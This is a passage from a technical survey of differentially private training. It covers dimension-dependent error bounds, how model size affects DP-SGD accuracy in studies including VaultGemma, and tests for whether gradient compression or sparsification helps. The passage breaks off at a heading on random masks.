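The averaging bounds also apply to accurate answers, and a single training step does not need one. The descent bound shows that a sequence of very inaccurate updates can still make progress. Peter, Tsfadia and Ullman (2024), in *Smooth Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Algorithms via Padding-and-Permuting Fingerprinting Codes*, note that the original fingerprinting bound does not cover crude answers. If all records lie in a known ball, an algorithm can publish the ball's centre without reading any data and be off by at most the radius. They prove that when the ball's location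 is unknown, an error of λ times the radius still requires about √d/λ people. Clipped gradients lie in a known ball around zero, so this stronger result does not apply directly to a DP-SGD step.

Bassily and colleagues also assumed that the parameters stay within a bounded region. *Lower Bounds for Differentially Private ERM* (Liu and Lu, 2022) removed this assumption by extending a hard loss beyond the region so that moving any outside point back to the region's edge never raises the loss. Moving the output back is post-processing, which preserves privacy, so a private algorithm that did well on the extended loss would also do well on the original, which is impossible. The bound √(d·log(1/δ))/(Nε) therefore holds for general convex losses, with or without limits on the parameters.

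A suitable limit on the parameters can help, however. Wang and Xu replace √d with the Gaussian width of the allowed region, which is the average, over random Gaussian vectors, of the largest dot product with any point in the region. For a ball of radius 1 in a million dimensions, the width is about 1,000, the same as √d, so nothing is gained. If instead the absolute values of the parameters may add up to at most 1, the width is about 5. This helps only if such a small region contains a good model, and neural networks are not normally trained under such a limit.

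### Losses for which d drops out

A generalized linear model, such as logistic regression, uses a record's features x only through the weighted sum w·x. The gradient for each record is a multiple of x, and changing w in a direction perpendicular to every x in the dataset leaves all predictions unchanged. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a million genetic measurements. The rank r of the data, which is the number of independent directions the records span, is at most 1,000, so noise in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 999,000, does not affect the training loss.

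Liu and Lu use this to explain an error bound of √r/(Nε) that earlier researchers had proved for these models. For the patients at ε = 1, this bound is about 0.03, while √d/(Nε) is 1, which guarantees nothing. The √r bound holds only if the parameters are unconstrained. If the algorithm has to pull them back into a bounded region after each step, noise in the irrelevant directions can affect the relevant ones, and the √d lower bound applies again even when r is small.

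Lowy and colleagues also prove rank-based rates for non-convex generalized linear models. One use for such models is fine-tuning the last layer of a neural network, where the features are the outputs of the layers below.

Gradients rarely lie exactly in a few directions, so Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, use a weaker condition called restricted Lipschitz continuity. It assigns the loss a list of coefficients G₀, G₁, …, G_d. For each k, there must be k fixed directions such that the part of the gradient outside them has length at most G_k for all parameter values. G₀ is the usual limit on the length of the whole gradient, and G_d is zero. The condition applies to the average gradient over the dataset, so the gradients of individual records may still point elsewhere.

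If G_k falls at least as fast as G₀k^(−a) for some a above 1/2, the excess loss of DP-SGD on a convex problem is at most a constant times

G₀D · (√(k ln(1/δ))/(Nε) + k^(−a)),

for any choice of k. The first term is the effect of noise in k dimensions, and the second covers the gradient outside them. The best k gives a bound proportional to (√(ln(1/δ))/(Nε))^(2a/(1+2a)), which does not contain d. For a = 1, N = 10,000 and ε = 1, and leaving out the logarithm, the best k is about 460 and the bound is about 0.004 times G₀D. The general rate for a million parameters would be 0.1.

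The proof has to account for the noise moving the parameters a distance that grows with √d. The gradient is small outside the k main directions, but its product with that distance may not be small. Li and colleagues handle this by dividing the space into bands of k, 2k, 4k and more dimensions, so that the narrow bands contain little noise and the wide ones contain little gradient.

DP-SGD adds noise in all d directions, and it does not have to find the important ones for this to work. But the theorem needs a step size and a penalty for moving away from the starting point that both depend on the coefficients. The number of steps also grows with d, so a larger model takes longer to train even though the error bound stays the same.

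Li and colleagues tested the idea by privately estimating a kind of median from 10,000 records at ε = 2. The loss grew with the dimension when all coordinates had equal weight in the distance measure, but stayed nearly constant when the k-th coordinate had weight 1/√k or 1/k. The coefficients G_k in this problem are the square roots of the weights, so they fall only as k^(−1/4) and k^(−1/2). This is too slow for the dimension-free theorem to apply, so DP-SGD did better here than the theory guarantees.

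Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, training about 7 million of its parameters at ε = 8. Accuracy was about 90%, against 92% without privacy. They collected the averaged gradients from 2,000 steps and found the directions that best account for them. They then trained again, keeping only each gradient's component along the top 100 directions but still adding noise to all 7 million parameters. Accuracy recovered to the original level, which shows that nearly all of the useful signal was in those 100 directions.

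This is good evidence that fine-tuning gradients are concentrated, but weaker evidence that the theorem explains the result. A language model's loss is not convex, and Li and colleagues say that they have not fully validated the condition. The size of the gradients along the k-th direction also fell slowly, roughly as k^(−0.6). If that continued over a long list of directions, the length of the part outside the first k would fall only as about k^(−0.1), much more slowly than the k^(−1/2) that the theorem requires.

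## Whether larger models do worse in practice

Early experiments with DP-SGD found that small models did better than large ones, as the √d in the noise suggests. Later experiments used larger batches, better tuning and pretrained models, and often found the opposite. Recent work on language models explains much of this difference. It found that, for a fixed amount of computation, the best private model is much smaller than the best non-private one, because a smaller model leaves more computation for the large batches that private training needs.

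### Early results that favoured small models

*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2020) compares networks that learn directly from pixels with models built on ScatterNet, a fixed transform that responds to edges and textures at several angles. ScatterNet is the same for every dataset, so applying it uses none of the privacy budget. It turns each CIFAR-10 picture into 15,552 numbers, and a linear classifier on those numbers has about 155,000 parameters. Tramèr and Boneh searched over batch sizes and learning rates for every model. At ε = 3, the linear classifier reached 67.0% accuracy, a small convolutional network on the same features reached 69.3%, and a convolutional network trained from pixels reached 59.2%.

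Tramèr and Boneh found that model size did not explain why private models trained on ScatterNet features beat networks trained on raw pixels. Cutting the pixel-trained network from 551,000 parameters to 168,000 made little difference. On handwritten digits, the linear ScatterNet model had 40,000 parameters and still beat a pixel-trained network with 26,000. The models differed in how fast they learned. The best learning rate for private training was about a tenth of the best rate for noiseless training, because the noise averages out over many small steps. At that low rate, training went about equally well with and without noise, and the ScatterNet models learned faster in both cases. The pixel-trained networks overtook them only with about ten times as much private data.

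Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*, found a clearer effect of size. They trained two standard image networks, ResNet-18 with about 11.7 million parameters and ResNet-50 with about 25.6 million, on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. They trained both for 10 passes through the data with a batch size of 1,024 and tuned the learning rate for each.

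| ε | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 13.2 | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| 71 | 11.3% | 7.7% |
| about 10⁷ | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| 10⁹ | 55.4% | 58.8% |

The smaller network did better at every ε that gives meaningful privacy protection, but both networks had almost failed at those values because the noise was so large. At ε = 4.6 the noise multiplier was 0.56, so the noise had a length of about 1.9 for ResNet-18 and 2.8 for ResNet-50, while the average clipped gradient cannot be longer than 1. The experiment therefore shows that the larger network does worse when noise overwhelms the gradient, but not what happens with less noise per step.

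In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Model Size on Differential Private Classification*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2021) also reported that ResNet-50 did much worse than ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 test pictures at ε = 5. We put little weight on this result because they report 98% accuracy on the training pictures for both private networks, far above the 81.5% that a well-tuned network later reached at the looser ε = 8. Their theorem that accuracy falls to random guessing as the dimension grows concerns a classifier trained on data with noise added to every feature of every record, not DP-SGD.

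### What tuning and larger batches changed

In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) aimed to show that standard large networks can work with DP-SGD. They first trained WRN-40-4, a 40-layer wide residual network with about 8.9 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. They then added one change at a time and measured accuracy on 5,000 images held out from training.

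| Training set-up, each row adding to the last | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batch size of 256, no normalisation | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Batch size of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% |
| 16 altered copies of each picture | 78.4% |
| Averaging the parameters over recent steps | 79.7% |

Group normalisation rescales the network's activations separately for each picture. The usual alternative, batch normalisation, mixes information between pictures, so clipping would no longer bound one picture's influence. Weight standardisation rescales the weights. The altered copies are random crops and mirror images. De and colleagues average the gradients of all copies of a picture before clipping, so one picture can still change the sum by at most C. Averaging the parameters is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

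These changes added 29 percentage points without changing the number of layers or their widths. Results with the smaller WRN-16-4 also suggest that accuracy depends on more than model size. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, Shanmugam and colleagues reached 37% to 40% with ordinary DP-SGD, while De and colleagues reached 71.9% with the same kind of network.

The gain from size was much smaller. WRN-16-4 has less than a third as many parameters as WRN-40-4.

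| ε | WRN-16-4 accuracy | WRN-40-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 81.4% |

The comparison at ε = 8 also does not isolate the effect of size, because the larger network had a batch size of 16,384 and 32 copies of each picture, while the smaller one had 4,096 and 16. De and colleagues show separately that larger batches and more copies both help the smaller network, so size may explain little of the two-point gap. The table does show that tripling the number of parameters did no noticeable harm. In further experiments, De and colleagues found that the best depth increases with ε, which agrees with the smaller network's narrow lead at ε = 1.

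De and colleagues also trained a 50-layer network from scratch on ImageNet, with a batch size of 16,384 and four copies of each picture. It reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8, while the ResNet-50 of Kurakin and colleagues had reached 5.0% at the looser ε = 13.2. The architectures differ slightly and De and colleagues used far more computation, but their network was about the same size and much more accurate under a stricter guarantee.

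### Starting from a pretrained model

The benefit of size is clearer when a model is pretrained on public data and only fine-tuned privately. De and colleagues pretrained networks of several depths on 300 million labelled images, then fine-tuned them privately on ImageNet at ε = 8 with a batch size of 1,024. When they trained only the final layer, accuracy rose from 75.4% with 50 layers to 79.9% with 200. The final layer has about 2 million weights at either depth, so the deeper network supplied better features without adding noise.

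Larger networks also did better when every layer received noise. De and colleagues pretrained WRN-40-4 and the much wider WRN-28-10 (about 36.5 million parameters) on small versions of ImageNet images, then fine-tuned both on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8 the wider network reached 96.6% accuracy and the narrower one 95.6%, and the wider one was more accurate at every ε they tried. It had also been more accurate on the pretraining task, at 62.4% against 57.4%. In all their experiments, the model that did better in pretraining also did better after private fine-tuning.

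Their strongest result came from an even larger network pretrained on 4 billion images. Training its final layer privately with a batch size of 262,144 gave 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 0.5, compared with 88.5% without privacy. The guarantee covers only the ImageNet pictures, so it does not protect people whose data was used in pretraining.

Language models show the same pattern. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*, cite two studies in which larger pretrained models did better in private fine-tuning, one of them *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, by Li, Tramèr and colleagues. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that this was the opposite of what they had found on images, and suggested that fine-tuning a language model may take place in a small number of directions. The DistilRoBERTa experiment in the previous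 section, where 100 directions held nearly all the useful signal, fits that suggestion, but it tested only one model size, so it can't show that concentrated gradients are why larger models do better.

### Very wide networks

Extra parameters can also be harmless without pretraining. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer networks from scratch on 50,000 handwritten digits at ε = 1, using every image in every step. They varied the width so that the number of parameters ranged from about 10,000 to 10 million. Accuracy rose until the networks had about 100,000 parameters, then stayed flat.

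Their theorem covers a simpler model, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training changes only the p weights of the second. With m inputs and N training examples, the test loss of the private model differs from that of the non-private one by at most about

m/(Nε) + √(m/N) + √(N/m^1.5),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound does not contain p, because a wider network needs less training. A prediction adds up contributions from p features, so each example's gradient has a length of about √p, and the clipping norm has to grow in step. But more weights also move the prediction in the right direction at once, so the best training time is proportional to 1/p. The noise that builds up on one weight is proportional to the clipping norm times the training time, which is 1/√p. A prediction adds up p independent errors of that size, which multiplies them by √p,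 and the width cancels out.

The theorem requires N to lie between m and m^1.5, and p to be at least about N². CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs and 50,000 pictures, so p would have to be in the billions. At ε = 1, the three terms would be 0.06, 0.25 and 0.54, which add up to almost as much as the loss of a model that always outputs zero. The handwritten digits fall outside the range for N, since m^1.5 is about 22,000. We take the theorem as proof that a large parameter count need not hurt private training, but not as a prediction for real networks.

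### Dividing a fixed amount of computation

The studies above mostly measure how accuracy changes when the model grows and the training recipe stays similar. A lab with a fixed amount of compute has to trade model size against the number of examples processed, because training compute is proportional to the product of the two. With a tenth of the parameters, it can process ten times as many examples, in larger batches or more steps.

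McKenna and colleagues studied this choice for BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Using the training runs described earlier, they fitted a function that predicts the loss from the model size, the number of steps and the per-coordinate noise v. For any ε, dataset size and amount of computation, they could then list the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that stay within that amount of computation. They could compute v for each combination with a privacy accountant and pick the one with the lowest predicted loss.

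The best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With data from 100 million people and 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, the best size was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. In private training, once computation passes a certain point, only data from more people or a larger ε reduces the loss much further. The next table gives the best model size at about that point.

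| People in the dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.6 million | 4.6 million | 17 million |
| 1 million | 4.6 million | 19 million | 17 million |
| 10 million | 17 million | 49 million | 70 million |
| 100 million | 130 million | 330 million | 330 million |
| 1 billion | 330 million | 330 million | 330 million |

The smallest model had 4.5 million parameters, so for the entries with 4.6 million, an even smaller model might have done better. Most of the entries with 330 million parameters use about the same amount of computation, 10²³ operations, so they may reflect the limit of the search.

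One of their comparisons shows what goes wrong when a lab copies a non-private training recipe. Each of three configurations used 10¹⁹ operations on data from 10 million people. The 335-million-parameter model, close to the usual non-private choice, was limited to a batch size of 1,295 and did very badly at most values of ε. The same computation allowed a batch size of 15,879 with 41 million parameters, or 283,061 with 4.5 million. Smaller models have fewer coordinates, and their larger batches leave far less noise on each one because the noise multiplier grows more slowly than the batch size.

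Even with the privacy guarantee loosened to ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against an attacker trying to find out who took part, the best ratio of training text to parameters behaved more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the non-private one.

McKenna and colleagues note that they tested only one family of models, trained from scratch on one dataset, and that they inferred the effect of larger batches from v alone. When they checked this assumption on their smallest model, smaller batches gave a lower loss than larger ones with the same v at medium and high noise, which they could not fully explain.

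### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), extends the method of McKenna and colleagues, for example by estimating the best learning rate separately for each model size and noise level. The model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction, good evidence that the method works well beyond the original BERT experiments.

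Google's accounts differ on how much the method determined the model's size. In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that they used the method to find how much computation a 1-billion-parameter model needed and how to divide it among batch size, steps and sequence length. The model card, Google's *vaultgemma 1b*, lists model size among the things the method determined. The team shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) to allow larger batches.

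VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.61. The formula for noise length gives 0.61 × √1,000,000,000 / 518,000, or about 0.04 times the clipping norm. The running example has a thousandth as many parameters but a noise length of 1, so VaultGemma's large batch more than makes up for its size.

The batch also required a lot of computation. Training processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, compared with about 20 under the usual rule for non-private training. Under that rule, the same computation would have trained a model of roughly 50 billion parameters.

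The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person. Sinha and colleagues compared the model's test scores (in per cent) with those of two non-private models, the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B and the older GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
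| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now gives models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. That seems slightly generous, since VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on three of the six shared tests and clearly trails it on two. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, VaultGemma's score is close to guessing. Privacy is also not the only reason for the gap to Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older data and architecture of Gemma 2.

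Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, also compared VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture but has twice as many parameters. VaultGemma's text was less factually accurate than that of the non-private Gemma models. VaultGemma was still the model they chose in September 2026 to study private pretraining, and no larger language model trained privately from scratch appears to have followed it.

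### What to measure before shrinking a model

The first thing to work out is how the noise length, σ√d/n, compares with the average clipped gradient at the largest batch the hardware can handle. Cutting the number of parameters to a quarter halves the noise length. Making the batch four times larger, with the same number of passes through the data, roughly halves it too and keeps the model's capacity, but training then takes fewer steps. For WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10, De and colleagues found that the best number of steps fell as the batch grew and then levelled off. Beyond that point, a larger batch needs more passes and therefore more computation, so a smaller model becomes more attractive.

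If a suitable public model comes in several sizes, it makes sense to compare them, training only the final layer at first. The results of De and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the best pretrained performance, even if it is the largest.

Each model size needs its own learning rate, number of steps and noise multiplier. In the experiments of Bombari and Mondelli, the best number of steps fell as the network got wider, so using the same settings for every size can make one size look worse than it is. Every tuning run on private data also reveals something about that data. Neither De and colleagues nor Tramèr and Boneh counted this privacy loss in their ε, but anyone deploying a model would have to count it or tune on public data.

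Models should be compared on the task that matters, because a model with a lower loss can do worse on that task. Ramesh and colleagues privately fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles about science. At ε = 16, the private model often predicted the text of an article better than the non-private one, but the articles it wrote contained a smaller share of correct claims (53.6% against 56.1%).

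Finally, measuring how many directions hold most of the gradient's energy can help in choosing a model size. If only a few do, the total length of the noise overstates its harm, and a large model may not need to be shrunk. It may also be possible to keep the large model and compress only its updates.

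## Testing whether compression will help

Compressing a model's updates reduces the noise but also discards part of the signal. A short calculation, done before training a compressed model, can estimate whether the reduction in noise outweighs the lost signal. It compares the share of the update's energy that survives compression with the noise that remains, both of which depend on the point at which compression happens.

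### Why a fixed support needs less noise

Suppose we choose k of the d coordinates, called the support, without looking at the private data, and let the update change only those. The algorithm sets the rest of every contributor's gradient to zero, so the other d − k coordinates of the sum are zero whoever takes part. They reveal nothing and need no noise. The parameters outside the support keep their current values. This differs from pruning, which sets the unselected weights to zero, as Makni, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPARTA*.

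In the example, a 1% support has k = 10,000 coordinates. The noise energy falls from 1 to 0.01, and the noise length from 1 to 0.1.

The server can pick any k perpendicular directions, not just coordinate axes, and describe each contributor's gradient by its k components along them. The noise is then added to those k components. Mapping the noisy result back to d coordinates is post-processing.

A support can come from a random draw, from public data, or from noisy gradients that the algorithm has already released. A support chosen using the raw gradients would need its own privacy protection, because one person's data could change which coordinates it includes.

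### Compress, clip, then add noise

The algorithm should compress each contributor's gradient, clip the result to length C, then sum the gradients and add noise to the k kept coordinates. Zhu and Blaschko (2021), in *Improving Differentially Private SGD via Randomly Sparsified Gradients*, prove that this order gives the same privacy guarantee as ordinary DP-SGD with the same σ. The *AdaDPIGU* method (2025) uses the same order.

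The sensitivity is C for any k. Clipping comes after compression, so no contributor can add a vector longer than C. The sensitivity can't be smaller than C, because a contributor's gradient might lie entirely inside the support, even if the support is a single coordinate. Each kept coordinate of the average therefore needs the same noise v whatever k is, so compression reduces the total noise only by reducing the number of noisy coordinates.

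Clipping before compressing is just as private but wastes signal. For example, suppose the clipping norm is 1 and a gradient of length 5 has half of its energy in the support. Compressing first leaves a vector of length 3.5, which clipping shortens to 1. Clipping first shortens the gradient to 1, and compression then shortens it to 0.71. The noise is the same in both cases.

Compressing after adding the noise is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. If the k coordinates to keep are fixed in advance, the result is the same as clipping, compressing and then adding noise to those coordinates. Compression removes the noise in the other coordinates but leaves the noise in the kept ones unchanged, and the signal there is weaker than it would have been if clipping had followed compression.

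Keeping the largest entries of the noisy update is worse than keeping the same number of entries fixed in advance, because many entries are large only due to noise. If noise dominated every coordinate, the largest 1% of entries would hold about 8% of the noise energy. In the example, that is roughly 0.08, compared with 0.01 for entries fixed in advance.

### The squared-error test

One way to judge compression is to ask whether it brings the released update closer to the true one. Let S be the squared length of the true averaged update, and s the part of S that lies inside the support, so that s/S is the retained energy. An uncompressed private update has an expected squared error of dv². A compressed one loses S − s and has noise energy kv². Zhang and Xie (2026), in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, therefore find that restricting the update to a support reduces the error if

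S − s < (d − k)v².

The discarded signal energy has to be smaller than the noise energy saved.

Suppose the true update in the example has length 0.3, so S = 0.09. For a 1% support, the right-hand side is 990,000 × 0.000001 = 0.99. The discarded energy cannot exceed 0.09, so every 1% support passes, including one that misses the signal completely. A vector of zeros also passes. Its squared error is 0.09, against 1 for the full private update, but a model that receives only zeros never learns. The zero vector passes whenever the noise is longer than the update, which is the same condition that makes compression look attractive.

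*On the Interaction Between Differential Privacy and Gradient Compression in Deep Learning* (Lin, 2022) shows that compression can greatly reduce squared error without making a model accurate. Lin clipped the gradients, added noise and then kept only the largest entries in each layer. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, this reduced the squared error at the start of training from 353 to as little as 14, and at some noise levels the network was more accurate with compression. Two larger models, one for images and one for text, had similar reductions in error, but their accuracy stayed close to random guessing.

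Lin also derived the clipping norm that minimises squared error when the noise is not divided by the number of contributors. This norm is the gradient's length divided by 1 + dσ², which is about a millionth of that length with a million parameters and σ = 1. The released update is then almost zero, and its noise-to-signal ratio is unchanged. Clipping norms chosen this way raised accuracy on some of Lin's tasks but lowered it on CIFAR-10.

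### The progress test

A better test asks how far the update can lower the loss. The descent bound for one noisy step also works for a compressed update, with s in place of S and k in place of d. At the best step size, the guaranteed progress is proportional to

s²/(s + kv²).

For the full update, s = S and k = d. The table applies both tests to the example, with S = 0.09.

| What the update keeps | Signal energy s | Noise energy kv² | Squared error | Progress, s²/(s + kv²) |
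|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.0074 |
| 1% support with half the energy | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| Random 1% support | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.000074 |
| Nothing (zero vector) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

Restricting the update to the support that holds half the energy gives about five times as much progress per step as the full update. Restricting it to the random support cuts the squared error to a tenth of the full update's but gives only 1% of its progress.

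The share of the energy that a support must retain to break even depends on the noise. When the noise is much larger than the update, a support with a share k/d of the coordinates must retain a share √(k/d) of the energy, or 10% for a 1% support. In the example, the noise energy is about 11 times S, and the threshold is about 15%. The threshold rises as the noise falls and reaches 100% with no noise, so compression cannot help in that case.

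Zhang and Xie also bound the gradient over a whole training run, and from this they derive a looser condition, that the support's share of the energy exceed its share of the coordinates. A 1% support with 5% of the energy would meet it, yet in the example that support makes only about a fifth of the full update's progress. They acknowledge that their condition covers only the noise term of the bound. Discarding signal also enlarges the term for how far the loss must fall from its starting value. If we choose the step size that minimises the two terms together, the support's share of the energy must again exceed √(k/d).

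Real gradients can be concentrated enough to pass this test. In a measurement without privacy, Zhang and Xie found that the top 10% of coordinates held 86.4% of the gradient's energy. At that concentration, a 10% support in the example would score 0.034, more than four times the full update's score. This is an upper limit because they identified the coordinates from exact gradients, while a private method has to find them through the noise.

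#### Estimating S and s

Measuring S and s on raw private gradients would use the data again, but a few ordinary DP-SGD steps give good estimates. The squared length of a noisy update is on average S + dv², and v is known, so subtracting dv² gives an estimate of S. In the example, a single noisy update gives S to within about 0.0015. Subtracting kv² from the squared length inside a 1% support gives s to within about 0.0005. Both estimates are post-processing, so they add no privacy loss beyond that of the steps themselves.

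The support has to be fixed before anyone looks at the noisy update used to test it, because otherwise the coordinates with the largest noise will seem to hold the most signal. The estimates also describe the average over one batch of contributors, which differs slightly from the average over the whole dataset.

### Random supports and re-clipping

A random support of k of the d coordinates keeps, on average, a share k/d of both the signal energy and the noise energy. Both terms in the progress formula shrink by this factor, so the progress does too. For example, an update restricted to a random 1% of the coordinates makes on average 1% of the full update's progress, at any noise level.

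Zhu and Blaschko prove a similar cancellation for noisy training without clipping. In their bound on the average gradient over a run, a random mask scales both the noise and the useful part of each step by k/d, so the factors cancel. The term for the starting loss grows by a factor of d/k, so masking makes the bound worse. They also find that masking does not help when training uses clipping but no noise.

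When clipping and noise act together, masking instead multiplies the noise term of the bound by (k/d)/κ and the other terms by 1/κ, where κ is an unknown number between k/d and 1. If κ is larger than k/d, the noise term shrinks while the others grow, so masking can help when the noise term dominates.

Masking makes each gradient shorter, so clipping shrinks it less. If every raw gradient has length 10, spread evenly over the coordinates, clipping the full gradient to C = 1 makes every entry ten times smaller. A random 1% of the entries has a length of only 1, so clipping leaves them unchanged. They reach the server ten times larger than in the full update, with the same noise v on each.

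#### Adding re-clipping to the test

Let a be the factor by which clipping after compression enlarges the kept signal. A step size a times smaller returns the signal to its old size and divides the noise by a. The progress is then proportional to

s²/(s + kv²/a²).

For the random 1% support, a is at most 10 if the gradients are evenly spread. The progress rises from 0.000074 to about 0.0008, which is 11% of the full update's progress. With stronger noise, this percentage would approach 100% without exceeding it. For the support that holds half the energy, a = √2 if every contributor's gradient also has half its energy there. The progress rises only from 0.037 to 0.0405, because compression has already removed most of the noise.

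By this calculation, a random support can at best match the full update, but Zhu and Blaschko find that it can do better. Their bound compares the two at the same step size, whereas this calculation uses the best step size for each. To estimate how much to mask, they assume that κ = √(k/d), based on the shape of their accuracy curves. Masking then lowers the bound if the noise term is larger than the sum of the other terms. For example, if the noise term is 4 and the others add up to 1, it is best to keep a quarter of the coordinates, which lowers the total from 5 to 4.

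κ = √(k/d) is also what evenly spread gradients give when clipping shortens them all both before and after masking. But if we choose the best step size separately for the masked and the full update, the advantage disappears from the bound. The contribution of the noise is the same for both, and the rest is larger with the mask. In this theory, random masking does the work of a smaller step size.

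Their experiments on a small CIFAR-10 network agree with the theory as they state it. Random masking lowered training accuracy when they removed either the clipping or the noise, and it helped when both were present and the noise was strong. For their main comparisons they searched over the clipping norm C and the length of training but took the other settings from earlier papers, so some of the gain may come from learning rates that were too high for the noise. This probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because changing C has much the same effect as changing the learning rate when most gradients are longer than C.

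Zhu and Blaschko also assume that individual gradients scatter roughly symmetrically around their average, and that at least a fraction √(k/d) of them lie within 3C/4 of it. If all of them lay within 3C/4 of an average shorter than C/4, every gradient would be shorter than C, so clipping would change nothing and the cancellation would return.

#### Clipping bias

The calculation with a assumes that clipping shrinks every contributor's gradient by the same factor. When gradients have different lengths, clipping shrinks the long ones more and can change the direction of the average. Suppose 900 contributors have a gradient of 1 on some coordinate and 100 have a gradient of −10. The true average is −0.1. After clipping to length 1, the average is +0.8, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

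Unlike the noise, clipping bias does not average out over many steps. In Zhang and Xie's bound, it sets a minimum error that neither more steps nor a smaller step size can lower. Compressing before clipping usually reduces the bias because fewer gradients exceed the clipping threshold C. Raising C reduces it further but increases the noise in proportion.

### Small and large privacy budgets

A smaller ε requires more noise, so compression should help most when the privacy guarantee is strict. Farokhi (2020) proved a version of this for convex losses in *Gradient Sparsification Can Improve Performance of Differentially-Private Convex Machine Learning*.

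Farokhi's algorithm keeps the k largest entries of the gradient and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies the result by a random matrix, which condenses it into roughly k·log(d/k) numbers, and adds Laplace noise to those. Compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a vector with few non-zero entries from a small number of random combinations, turns the noisy numbers back into an update. After enough steps, and leaving out constants and a factor that grows slowly with the number of steps, the excess loss is at most about

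√(d − k) + k²·log(d/k)/ε.

The first term comes from the discarded entries and does not depend on ε. The second comes from the noise. A comparable method without sparsification has an error of about d/ε. When ε is small, the noise dominates both bounds, and a small k gives a much lower error than d/ε. When ε is large, the noise hardly matters but the error from the discarded entries remains, so compression may not help. Because the constants are unknown, we can't use the bounds to find the ε at which compression stops helping.

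Farokhi's algorithm picks the largest entries of the private gradient, so one person's data could change the whole set. The noise is scaled to this worst case, so it is as large for a million people as for a hundred. If the entries are instead chosen without private data, the noise on the average gradient falls as 1/n, where n is the number of people.

Farokhi tested the method with a linear model that predicts interest rates from 10,000 loan records. The algorithm kept 5 entries of the gradient and encoded them as 20 numbers. At ε = 1, the sparse method had a lower loss than the one without sparsification, but at a larger ε it did not. These values of ε apply to a single training step, and the algorithm took 1,000 steps. Under basic composition, ε = 1 per step could add up to a total of 1,000, so even this small budget offers little protection over the whole run.

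In the running example, the progress test shows a similar switch from the compressed update to the full one. Adding contributors at a fixed σ reduces the noise, as a larger ε would. When 1% of the coordinates hold half the energy, compression's advantage shrinks as n grows and disappears at about 3,300 contributors per step, if S stays at 0.09. With 10,000 contributors, the full update scores 0.081 and the compressed one 0.045, because the compressed update now loses more by dropping half the signal energy than it gains by avoiding noise.

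## Updating fewer coordinates: sparsification

Sparsification beats the full update only when the kept coordinates hold much more than a proportional share of the gradient's energy, so the result depends on how the algorithm chooses them. The algorithm records its choice in a mask, which has a one for each kept coordinate and a zero for each of the others. Choosing the mask at random, from public data or from earlier noisy gradients uses no extra privacy budget, but selecting the largest entries of the raw gradient does.

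### How the chosen positions leak

The obvious method, called top-k, keeps the k largest entries of the summed gradient and adds noise only to those. The noise hides their values but not their positions. Suppose k is 10,000 and a certain coordinate ranks 10,000th with one person's gradient and 10,001st without it. The coordinate then appears in the release only when that person takes part. Differential privacy allows for an attacker who knows everyone else's data, and such an attacker can tell from the positions alone whether the person took part. The list that includes this coordinate has probability one if the person took part and zero otherwise, so no finite ε covers it, and more noise on the values would not help.

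Positions leak even more information when each client picks its own largest entries and sends them to a server. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) cites an attack by Kato and colleagues that infers the labels in a client's training data from only the positions it sent.

### Random masks

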